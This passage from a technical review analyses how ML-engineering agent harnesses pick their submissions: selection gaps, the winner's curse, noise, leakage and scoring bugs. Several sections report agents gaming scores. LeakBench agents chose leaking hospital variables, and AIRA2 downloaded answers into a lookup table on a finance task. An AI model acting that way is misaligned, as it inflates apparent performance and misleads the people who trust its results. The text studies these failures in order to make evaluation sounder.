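With Kimi K3, MLEvolve had the second-highest ceiling of the four harnesses tested, at 70.3, but its submissions scored lowest, at 63.9. AiScientist's submissions scored slightly higher, even though its ceiling was almost five points lower than MLEvolve's.

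A small selection gap does not by itself mean that an agent submits good work. An agent that produces only one candidate has a gap of zero, whatever the candidate's quality. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, MLEvolve had the largest gap, but its submissions still scored much higher than the single session's (42.9 against 32.4) because its pool of candidates was so much better.

### Why best-of-N lags

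Brilliantov and colleagues found that best-of-N produced as good a pool of solutions as a single session, but the solution it selected was worse than the single session's. They suggest that this is because each independent attempt designs its own validation split, so the harness ranks scores that aren't comparable. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods in the pool rather than with the number of candidates. They haven't tested this prediction.

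Hambardzumyan and colleagues found evidence for a poorer pool. Their agent AIRA2 normally evolves a shared population of solutions, with eight workers that each have a graphics processor (GPU). In one experiment they removed the evolution. Each worker started from scratch every time, with no memory of earlier attempts, and the harness submitted the best of everything the eight had produced. These are the mean percentile ranks on 30 tasks:

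| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| No evolution, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution, one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without evolution, the agent stopped improving early. It gained 1.2 points from two extra days, while the full system gained 4.2. After 72 hours, eight processors working independently did barely better than one processor that could build on its earlier work.

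AIRA2 scores all candidates on the same hidden validation data, so incomparable validation scores can't explain this result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report an oracle score for the version without evolution, so its exact loss in the final choice is unknown. But the full system's submissions fell about 4 points short of its oracle score at 24 hours, which puts that score near 76. If the version without evolution had produced an equally good pool, it would have had to lose about 12 points in the final choice, three times as much, using the same validation data. That seems unlikely, so most of the lag probably comes from a poorer pool.

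The two explanations are compatible. Independent attempts might produce a competitive pool at first and fall behind once further progress depends on refining earlier work. Brilliantov and colleagues gave best-of-N 24 hours on one processor and also saw it start strongly and then slow down. AIRA2 used eight times as much processor time in a day, so its version without evolution had used the same 24 processor-hours after three hours. It was already 5.2 points behind by then, which is evidence against a competitive start. However, each of the two scores compared has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the early deficit may be noise.

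The tasks probably don't explain the disagreement, because Brilliantov and colleagues used 29 of AIRA2's 30. Almost everything else differs. AIRA2 ran on Gemini 3 Pro and faster processors, and it compared best-of-N with evolutionary search, which Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test. An oracle score for AIRA2's independent attempts would do more to settle the question than another comparison of submissions.

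### Limits on comparing the numbers

Toledo and colleagues report a gap of 9 to 13 points in medal rate, while Brilliantov and colleagues report 1.9 to 6.8 points in percentile rank. The smaller numbers don't show that the problem has shrunk, because there is no fixed conversion between the two measures. With Kimi K3, for example, the single session's gap is 2.8 points in percentile rank and 5.6 points in medal rate.

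The better strategy can depend on the metric. With Gemma 4 31B, the single session was 4.0 percentile points worse than best-of-N, but its medal rate was 7.9 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant.

Task difficulty also affects the metrics differently. A bad choice lowers the medal rate only when the pool contains both solutions that would win a medal and solutions that wouldn't, and how often that happens depends on the tasks and the model. Bad choices also lower the percentile rank on hard tasks, where the pool may contain no medal-winning solution.

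Which strategy wins can also depend on the model. The single session beat best-of-N by 9.4 percentile points with DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 4.5 with Kimi K3. With DeepSeek V4 Flash it led by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, and with Gemma 4 31B best-of-N did better. For GLM 5.2, 5.0 points of best-of-N's deficit came from the choice of solution and 0.1 from the pool of candidates, but this split may not hold for other models.

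Agent rankings are unstable when they are based on few runs. Toledo and colleagues used their 20 runs per task to show that the same agents could have ranked differently with fewer. They recommend at least 10 runs per task and preferably 20. AIRA2's comparison with and without evolution used three runs.

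## What chance alone does to the highest validation score

An agent can compute every validation score correctly and still submit the wrong candidate, because its validation examples are a limited sample and some candidates will happen to do better on them than on new data. A simple model shows how much performance is lost this way and how the loss depends on the number of candidates and validation examples.

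### A model of quality and luck

Let $T$ be a candidate's true quality, the score it would get on an unlimited supply of new examples. Its validation score is

$$V = T + e$$

where $e$ is the luck of the sample. Suppose that $T$ varies between candidates with standard deviation $\sigma_T$ around an average $\mu$, that $e$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and that both follow normal distributions and are independent. The variance of the validation scores is then $\sigma_V^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2$, and the correlation between score and quality is $\rho = \sigma_T/\sigma_V$.

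Let $m(N)$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200.

An oracle that knew every $T$ would pick a candidate $\sigma_T\, m(N)$ better than the pool average. (A real oracle knows only the test scores, which contain some luck of their own.) Self-selection picks the highest $V$, which lies $\sigma_V\, m(N)$ above the average, but only part of that lead is real. For normal variables, the expected quality of a candidate with score $V$ is

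$$E[T \mid V] = \mu + \rho^2 (V-\mu)$$

so the expected gain from self-selection is

$$\rho^2 \sigma_V\, m(N) = \rho\,\sigma_T\, m(N)$$

The rest of the lead is luck. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by

$$\sigma_V\, m(N) - \rho\,\sigma_T\, m(N) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V}\, m(N)$$

Self-selection therefore recovers a share $\rho$ of the headroom, whatever the size of the pool.

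### Twenty candidates and a thousand examples

For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples, $\sigma_e = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 85% accuracy and 1,000 examples this is 1.13 percentage points. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, $\sigma_V$ is 1.51 and $\rho$ is 0.66. The table gives the results in points, with a larger pool and a larger validation set for comparison:

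| Candidates | Validation examples | Oracle's gain | Self-selection's gain | Selection gap | Winner overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2.75 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2.75 | 2.59 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

With 20 candidates and 1,000 examples, the winner will have an average validation score of 87.8% and an average true accuracy of 86.2%. Generating ten times as many candidates improves the submission about as much as using ten times as many validation examples (1.82 against 1.76), but it makes the winner's validation score much more misleading.

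The results from MLE-bench roughly match this model's predictions. In the best-of-N runs of Brilliantov and colleagues, self-selection recovered about 57% of the headroom. Doubling the time budget raised the ceiling, and self-selection recovered nearly the same share of that increase. In the model, a share of 57% means that the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4 times that of true quality. Not all of that noise has to be luck, since faulty validation code also lowers the correlation between score and quality.

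Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of the model more directly. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, which Hu and Tang scored on 600 held-out items. They then repeatedly split those items, using a small part to pick the best rewrite and the rest to measure its actual performance. When they used 16 items to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead over the round's average was real, depending on the setting.

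The normal model predicts that this share is $\rho^2$. Its average error was 0.064 across nine settings and 8 to 256 items. The error fell to 0.034 when Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of quality, which included occasional disastrous rewrites. In settings with such extremes, the normal formula made the scores look more reliable than they were.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

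Oil companies encountered this effect at auctions for drilling rights. Thaler (1988) traces the term *winner's curse* to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. When several companies estimate the value of the same rights, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated most. According to a passage quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*, a company's estimates for the tracts it wins will tend to be too high even if its estimates for all tracts are right on average.

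Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. A short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) needs no normal distributions. Let $k$ be the chosen option and $m$ the truly best one. Then

$$T_k - V_k \;\le\; T_k - V_m \;\le\; T_m - V_m$$

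The first step holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $m$ has the highest true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen option is on average no better than its estimate, and strictly worse if there is any chance of choosing wrongly.

Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options, but a simulation error made the curse look too small. Their correction (2007) gives the following values, where the separation between the options' true values and the overstatement are both in standard deviations of the noise:

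| Separation | Winner overstated by | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement is largest when the three options are equally good, but in that case it doesn't matter which one is picked. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and doesn't mean that the optimizer is making bad decisions. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for randomized experiments, where regret depends only on which option the experimenter picked, not on its estimated value.

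In the example with 20 candidates and 1,000 examples, the winner's validation score is on average 0.95 points above the true quality of the best candidate in the pool, and the winner is truly 0.63 points worse than that best candidate. The winner's score therefore overstates its own true quality by 1.58 points on average. The person who submits the winner loses only 0.63 points by not having the best candidate, but anyone who uses the winning validation score to forecast the test score will overestimate it by the full 1.58.

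*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies how far the highest score exceeds the best candidate's true quality when all candidates share one validation set. It proves that the excess is largest when all candidates are equally good. In that case, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it.

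The comparison can involve many more scores than finished candidates. A training program often saves a model at regular checkpoints and keeps the one with the best validation score, so 20 runs with 50 checkpoints each involve 1,000 scores. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) shows that for $N$ runs with $q$ checkpoints, the best score overstates the best true performance by at most about $\sqrt{2\ln(Nq)}$ times the standard deviation of the noise, or 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 scores. The real figure will usually be lower, partly because neighbouring checkpoints make similar predictions.

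### When more candidates make the choice worse

The gain $\rho\,\sigma_T\, m(N)$ can only rise with $N$, so in this model a larger pool never lowers the expected quality of the submission. Self-selection got worse after three candidates in the earlier five-candidate example, but that was a single pool with one set of errors. If the submission's average quality over many runs falls as the pool grows, the cause must be something other than equal, normally distributed luck.

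One possible cause is that some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose one candidate in 20 is scored on only 50 examples, which raises its $\sigma_e$ to 5 points, while the others are scored on 1,000. The expected gain from self-selection is then about 0.9 points with 20 candidates but only about 0.5 with 200. The gain is smaller because one of the ten noisy candidates in the larger pool has the highest score about 90% of the time, and that score contains almost no information about quality. A selector could discount the noisy scores before choosing if it could identify them.

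Heavy-tailed noise also makes the highest score less reliable. If large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score is more likely to come from an error than from an outstanding candidate, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a score. Bugs and leaked labels can cause these large errors.

The extra candidates may also be worse than the ones the agent already has. Suppose an agent has one good solution and adds others that are all 1 point worse, and each validation score has independent noise of 1.13 points. With one addition, the agent picks the worse solution 27% of the time. With 20, it picks a worse one 81% of the time, and the winner will usually look like an improvement.

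This is a realistic worry for agents that keep modifying a good solution. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they started from. They also prove that if all proposals are equally harmful, accepting any apparent improvement makes the solution steadily worse, even with fresh validation data in every round, and that having more proposals to choose from speeds up the decline.

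### Noise that the candidates share

The model so far assumes that each candidate has its own independent luck. Candidates scored on the same examples share much of it. If the validation set happens to contain many easy images, every score goes up. Write candidate $i$'s error as

$$e_i = c + \eta_i$$

where $c$ is the shared part and $\eta_i$ is the candidate's own. The shared part doesn't affect the ranking, so only the standard deviation of the own part, $\sigma_\eta$, matters for the choice. It takes the place of $\sigma_e$ in the formulas for the gain and the average overstatement.

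For two classifiers of about equal accuracy, the own part depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a fraction $d$ of the examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so $\sigma_\eta = \sqrt{d/2n}$. If both have 85% accuracy and make independent mistakes, $d$ is 25.5%. With 1,000 examples, lowering $d$ to 10% reduces $\sigma_\eta$ from 1.13 to 0.71 points and raises $\rho$ from 0.66 to 0.82. With 20 candidates, the selection gap falls from 0.63 to 0.34 points.

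This improvement disappears if each candidate uses a different validation split, because $c$ then differs between candidates and disturbs the ranking. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that best-of-N loses points because every attempt designs its own split, and these differences in $c$ could be one reason.

A paired comparison removes the shared part by comparing the candidates example by example. Suppose candidates C and D from the opening example got their 89.2% and 88.5% on the same 1,000 images, with C alone right on 40 images and D alone right on 33. The images that both got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better. The standard error of C's seven-image lead is $\sqrt{40+33}$, or 8.5 images. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 33 would occur about half the time. Treating the two scores as separate measurements would discard much of the available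 information and give a standard error of 14 images.

Real models share many of their mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, versus the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models of equal accuracy, this overlap makes the standard error of the difference between their scores about 37% smaller than it would be with independent mistakes.

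Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every measured accuracy was within 1 percentage point of its true value. The standard bound allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for the models' similarity allows about four times as many. Similarity raised the limit more in an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where the 20 highest-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images. Accounting for similarity there allowed 12 times as many models as the standard bound.

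Similar models therefore overfit less to the data used to rank them. But picking the best of them also gains less, because two classifiers that agree on 97.6% of examples can't differ by more than 2.4 points in accuracy.

### Estimating the noise

If an agent stores every candidate's prediction for every validation example, it can estimate the noise without retraining by using the bootstrap, a general resampling method. The agent draws $n$ examples at random, with replacement, from the $n$ in the validation set, scores every candidate on this sample, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The standard deviation of a candidate's score across the samples estimates $\sigma_e$. The standard deviation of the difference between two candidates' scores estimates the paired noise, as long as both are scored on the same sample each time.

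Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary when the score is a simple average over many examples, because the usual standard error formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated metrics.

Both methods need care when examples come in groups, such as several scans of one patient. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. The bootstrap can account for groups by drawing whole groups instead of single examples.

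*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the same program with several random seeds on the same questions measures only prediction noise. A classifier that always gives the same answers has no prediction noise, but its score would still change on a new set of questions.

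Whether variation between seeds counts as error depends on what the agent will submit. If it submits the predictions of a model it has already trained, a lucky seed that produced a better model is a real advantage and belongs in $T$. If it will retrain the winning program before submitting, it loses that advantage, and the variation between seeds becomes part of $e$. The agent can reduce this variation by averaging over several seeds, but only more examples reduce the data noise.

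Wang compares two language models in training, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified as the test. Model B scored higher than model A throughout training, but the strength of the evidence depended heavily on the analysis. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With a paired bootstrap, B led by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

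An agent can also estimate the spread of true quality by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance of the validation scores, which is $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2$ when the noise is independent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and $\sigma_e$ is 1.13, then $\sigma_T$ is about 1.0 and $\rho$ about 0.66. With a shared validation set, the agent should subtract $\sigma_\eta^2$ instead, because the shared part of the noise doesn't add to the spread. Hu and Tang used this method on their rewriting loops to predict what share of the winner's lead was real. Their average error was 0.10, although estimates from a single run with 16 items varied a lot.

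### How many examples it takes to tell two candidates apart

Miller gives a formula for the number of examples needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ between two models. With the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the paired difference on a single example. (For models whose answers vary between runs, Miller adds a term for that variation, which shrinks with repeated sampling.) In Miller's own example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. For two classifiers of similar accuracy, $\omega^2$ is roughly $d$, the share of examples on which exactly one is right:

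| True difference | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 25.5% (independent mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 80,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of examples needed. If $d$ is unknown, one can estimate it using Wang's rule of thumb from language-model benchmarks, which is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's own score. At 85% accuracy, this gives a $d$ of about 13%, so a 1-point difference requires 10,000 examples.

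Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

These sample sizes are for someone who wants to claim that one candidate is better. An agent that only has to choose one to submit can manage with fewer examples, because mixing up two nearly equal candidates lowers the true score only slightly. If the true difference is $\delta$ and the paired standard error is $s$, choosing the higher score loses $\delta\,\Phi(-\delta/s)$ on average, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This average loss is at most about $0.17s$, which occurs when $\delta$ is about $0.75s$. With 1,000 examples and $d$ at 10%, $s$ is 1 point, so choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates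 loses at most 0.17 points on average, although proving a 1-point difference between them would take nearly 8,000 examples.

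## Why complex solutions can score well on validation and badly on test

The calculations so far treat a validation score as a single measurement, usually with the same amount of random error for every candidate. That's reasonable for a short program that trains one model with fixed settings. A complex candidate, meaning one with more steps, more models or more flexible models, may compare hundreds of versions of itself on the validation data before it outputs a score. It also has more places for a bug, and its score may vary more by chance. All of these can raise its validation rank without improving its test score.

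### Choices made inside a candidate

A training program often uses the validation data to make some of its own choices. It may keep the best checkpoint (early stopping), try different thresholds (the predicted probability above which the model answers yes), try different weights for averaging several models, or train another model to combine their predictions (stacking). If the program then reports a score on the same examples, that score is the best of many, so it is subject to the winner's curse even before the harness compares it with the scores of other solutions.

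Suppose two candidates are scored on the same validation set. The simple one trains one model for a fixed number of steps and has a true accuracy of 87%. The complex one trains five models, checks each at 20 checkpoints and reports the best of the 100 scores. Assume that all 100 versions have a true accuracy of 86%, and that their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 100 independent draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the complex candidate will report about 87.3%. The ceiling that Pintelas and Livieris derived gives 87.5%. If the simple candidate's score has a random error of the same size, the complex one wins about two times in three, and each time the agent selects a solution whose true accuracy is one point lower.

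This is close to a worst case, because neighbouring checkpoints share much of the random error in their validation scores. Early stopping also finds checkpoints that really are better, and that part of the validation gain carries over to the test set.

Cross-validation doesn't fix this problem. If you choose the best checkpoint in each fold by its validation score and report that same score, each of the five scores is too high on average, and so is their mean.

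Building an ensemble adds more choices based on validation scores. A common greedy method starts with the best single model and keeps adding whichever model most improves the ensemble's validation score. Choosing five models from 20 this way takes 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 90 comparisons, in addition to those used to pick each model's checkpoint. Pintelas and Livieris argue that the validation score's upward bias compounds with every added member. They derive the bound for runs and checkpoints but not for ensemble size. Their claim about ensemble size may not hold generally, because successive ensembles share most of their members, so their scores tend to move together, and because averaging more models usually makes the predictions steadier.

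Their own system, GeNeX, creates new networks by combining the weights of trained ones, without using the validation set. It outperformed other ensembles on four image tasks with limited data. But GeNeX differs from those ensembles in several ways, so this doesn't prove that it did better because it used the validation set less.

A single candidate can involve many choices. According to an NVIDIA blog post on using language-model agents for tabular data, the winning entry in a March 2026 Kaggle competition was a four-level stack of 150 models, selected from 850. Since it won, making that many choices evidently doesn't always ruin a solution.

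### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model benefits from information it wouldn't have when making real predictions. It is also common in research done by people. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

Preprocessing can easily leak validation labels into a model's inputs. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of the rows that share it. If the program computes these averages before splitting the data, each validation row's own label becomes part of its input. A customer's own label makes up a quarter of the encoded value in a postcode with four customers, and all of it in a postcode with one.

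Oversampling can cause a similar leak. SMOTE, an oversampling method, creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending similar real ones. If the program does this before the split, some training examples will be partial copies of validation examples. The remedy in both cases is to split first and do the preprocessing on the training part alone. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* reports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that this remedy is well known but rare in published code.

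Groups of related examples cause another kind of leak. Suppose a dataset has five X-rays of each patient and the program assigns 80% of the X-rays to training at random. More than 99% of the validation X-rays will then show a patient who also appears in the training data. The model can score well on validation by recognising patients, which won't help with the new patients in the test set.

Time-ordered data causes the same kind of problem. With a random split of daily sales figures, a model can learn from Tuesday's and Thursday's sales to predict Wednesday's, but the test set may cover the following month.

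*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured how much five kinds of leak inflate AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The experiment used eight tabular datasets, three models and five splits of each dataset. Target encoding on all the data raised AUC by 2.42 points on average (95% interval 0.62 to 4.89). Using all the labels to choose the input variables added 1.93 points, and duplicate rows on both sides of the split added 1.52. The other two kinds had no significant effect. The experiment didn't cover leaks through groups or time.

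Those three leaks raised apparent accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is enough to affect which candidate is selected. In the earlier pool of 20 candidates with 1,000 validation examples, a randomly chosen candidate given 2 extra points on validation would finish first about a third of the time, compared with 5% without them.

Agents quickly find leaks when a score rewards them. *LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build clinical prediction models. Hospital records contain variables, such as length of stay, that are unknown when the prediction is made. On a database of 430,731 hospital admissions, the agents selected length of stay, late laboratory results and procedures. These variables raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare outcomes, by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They raised AUC by only 0.07, so the choice of metric affects how suspicious the result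 looks.

The agents with the highest apparent scores in *LeakBench* were the ones that failed its audit. On records from several hospitals, a Qwen model that wrote its own code had an apparent score of 0.28 on the precision-recall measure, but 0.14 without the leak.

If the test file also includes the length of stay, the candidate will do well on the test too, so it will have no selection gap. Its weakness will appear only when a hospital tries to use it. Leaks in a benchmark's own files have the same effect. Brilliantov and colleagues found that four of their 30 MLE-bench tasks could be impossible or open to cheating, and repaired them before comparing harnesses.

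Hambardzumyan and colleagues found leaks of this kind when they ran the agent AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but a manual audit of the code raised concerns about five of those. On a financial question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a published best of 0.78. An oracle that selected on test scores alone would also have picked the lookup table. Some of the other concerns were milder, such as those on two tasks where the agent had started from models already trained for a very similar purpose.

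### Bugs in the scoring code

When a candidate's own program computes its validation score, a bug can produce any score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent working on a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The metric was log loss, where 0 is a perfect score.

The agent's program stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_b", but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function couldn't match the text to the numbers and returned a loss of 0.0 whatever the model predicted. The model was unremarkable. A search that ranks candidates by this score will keep the faulty one in first place until the end, because no other candidate can score better.

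A bug can also produce a believable result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent reproducing a paper on classifying signals. The agent generated artificial data by adding noise to a typical curve for each class. Before classifying the signals, its program fitted the same type of curve to each one. This recovered the parameters that defined the class, which practically gave the classifier the answer. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, the same improvement as in the original paper, and the agent took the match as confirmation that its method worked.

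*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports related problems in two open-source systems that automate research. The systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, used test data during training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. The experiments come from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which tested for each problem separately and used an invented task to rule out answers remembered from the internet.

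Even a rare fault matters in a large pool. Suppose 2% of candidates have a bug that gives them an unbeatable score. The chance that a pool of $N$ independent candidates contains at least one is

$$1-0.98^N$$

which is 33% for 20 candidates and 98% for 200. Whenever there is one, self-selection submits it.

If these bugs are unrelated to quality, the faulty winner is on average no better than a random pick. In the earlier model with 1,000 validation examples, self-selection from 20 candidates gained 1.24 points over a random pick, and self-selection from 200 gained 1.82. With the 2% fault rate, those gains drop to about 0.83 and 0.03, and the largest gain now comes from a pool of about 15.

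Longer programs should have more faults. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a bug that inflates the validation score. A program with four steps then has a 2% chance of at least one such bug, and a program with 20 steps has a 9.5% chance. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the long programs would account for more than four-fifths of the faulty candidates. Real bugs aren't independent. In a tree or evolutionary search, a candidate can inherit a bug from its parent, so one mistake may spread through much of the pool.

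### Flexible models on small datasets

A flexible model can fit many different patterns, and with little data, the pattern it fits depends heavily on the particular training examples and the random seed. Its score may therefore vary a lot between training runs, and this variation is noise if the agent retrains the model before submitting it.

Noisier scores make flexible candidates more likely to rank first. Suppose a pool has ten simple candidates and ten flexible ones, and true accuracy has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point in both groups. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the simple candidates and 1.5 for the flexible ones, a flexible candidate will have the highest score about 80% of the time. Submitting the top scorer will then be about 1.1 points better than submitting a random pick, compared with 1.4 points better if the pool had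 only the ten simple candidates.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often a search over a model's settings ends with a choice that does worse on test than one it had made earlier. At any point in the search, the leader is the candidate with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning* is the best test score among all leaders so far minus the current leader's test score.

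Suppose an agent tries the five image classifiers from the opening example in alphabetical order. A, B and C each take the validation lead in turn. C has the best test score of the three, so there is no overtuning, even though the selection gap is 1.2 points. D has a higher test score than C but doesn't count because it never leads. If the agent had tried D before C, D would have led until C replaced it, and the overtuning would be 1.2 points. Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest test improvement over the first candidate, here 88.3 − 85.8 = 2.5 points, to get a relative overtuning of 48%. At 100%, the search has lost all of that improvement.

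A re-analysis of seven published collections of tuning runs excluded the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 10% in 70% of runs, including those with none, and above 100% in about 10%, which means the final choice was worse than the first configuration tried. Results varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% lost all their gains.

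One collection allows a comparison of simple and flexible models. It has 14,400 runs on ten classification datasets, each trying 500 random configurations of one learning method. Elastic Net is a linear model with penalties on large coefficients. XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees, and the Funnel MLP is a neural network. The figures below follow from the statistical models that Schneider and colleagues fitted, for accuracy with 500 labelled examples and a single validation split:

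| Method | Odds of overtuning, relative to Elastic Net | Generalization gap, points | Selection gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net | 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| CatBoost | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Funnel MLP | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about half and reduced the selection gap by 1.0 points. Using five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split reduced the gap by 0.7 points. These are averages across all four methods.

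### How much of this is due to complexity itself

The table is fairly direct evidence that flexibility matters, because every method tried the same number of configurations on the same datasets. The number of configurations had a smaller effect. In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning roughly doubled between the start and the end of a search, but were five times higher for CatBoost than for Elastic Net. Repeated cross-validation also removed much of the flexible methods' overtuning, as one would expect if noisy scores were the cause.

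But the methods also differ in how varied their configurations are. Elastic Net has only a couple of important settings, so many of its 500 configurations are probably almost the same model, and picking the wrong one makes little difference. A flexible method produces a more varied pool, so the choice matters more, for better or worse. Its larger selection gap doesn't mean that its final submission was worse than Elastic Net's.

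The pattern also varies between collections. In two of the others, boosted decision trees were among the methods least prone to overtuning, despite being very flexible, and neural networks were among the most prone.

In 2010, Cawley and Talbot made a narrower comparison using kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. Schneider and colleagues describe the pair's experiments on artificial data, in which the validation score kept improving while the test score got worse. The evidence on real data was more limited. Cawley and Talbot found that a more flexible formula for similarity could overfit the validation data more than a simple one. This comparison changes only one part of one method, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of complexity. But a more flexible formula usually has more settings to tune, so the number of choices probably grew too.

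The case against complexity is weaker for whole programs written by agents. In *LeakBench*, a simple procedure that keeps adding whichever variable most improves the score also chose the invalid variables, without being told to. The chatbot bug came from a mismatch between two lines of code, so even a very short program could contain it.

A better experiment would have agents write short and long solutions to the same tasks, allow each solution the same number of comparisons on the validation data, and score them all with the same external code. If the long solutions' scores still dropped more from validation to test, complexity itself would be the likely reason. Current evidence gives less reason to distrust a score because the program is long than because many comparisons were made to reach it or because the program computed it itself.

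## Setting up one hidden validation set for all candidates

A harness can avoid many of these faults by scoring every candidate itself, using the same code and examples each time and hiding the labels from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built this into AIRA2 under the name *Hidden Consistent Evaluation*, and AIRA2 did much worse without it. But Brilliantov and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they tried a hidden validation set with best-of-N.

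### Why candidates' own scores are hard to compare

Suppose two candidates diagnose a disease from X-rays. One splits the X-rays at random and reports an accuracy of 91%. The other keeps each patient's X-rays on one side of the split and reports 88%. The 91% estimates accuracy on new X-rays of patients already in the training data, while the 88% estimates accuracy on new patients. If the test set contains only new patients, the candidate with 88% may well be better.

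Candidates with sensible splits can still differ in how many examples they validate on, which examples they use, and exactly how they compute the metric. The harness then has to extract the score from the program's printed output, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that this step often produces missing or wrong scores.

In the earlier model with 20 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, self-selection gained 1.24 points over a random pick when all candidates used equally reliable methods. If half of the candidates use a validation method that adds 4 points to their scores, but their true quality is the same as everyone else's, self-selection will nearly always pick one of those ten and gain only about 1.02 points. If instead all 20 candidates have their own methods, with the same overall spread of inflation (a standard deviation of 2 points), the gain drops to about 0.75. This fits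 the prediction of Brilliantov and colleagues that the selection gap grows with the number of different validation methods in the pool. The loss would be larger if the candidates with careless validation also had worse models.

### How Hidden Consistent Evaluation works

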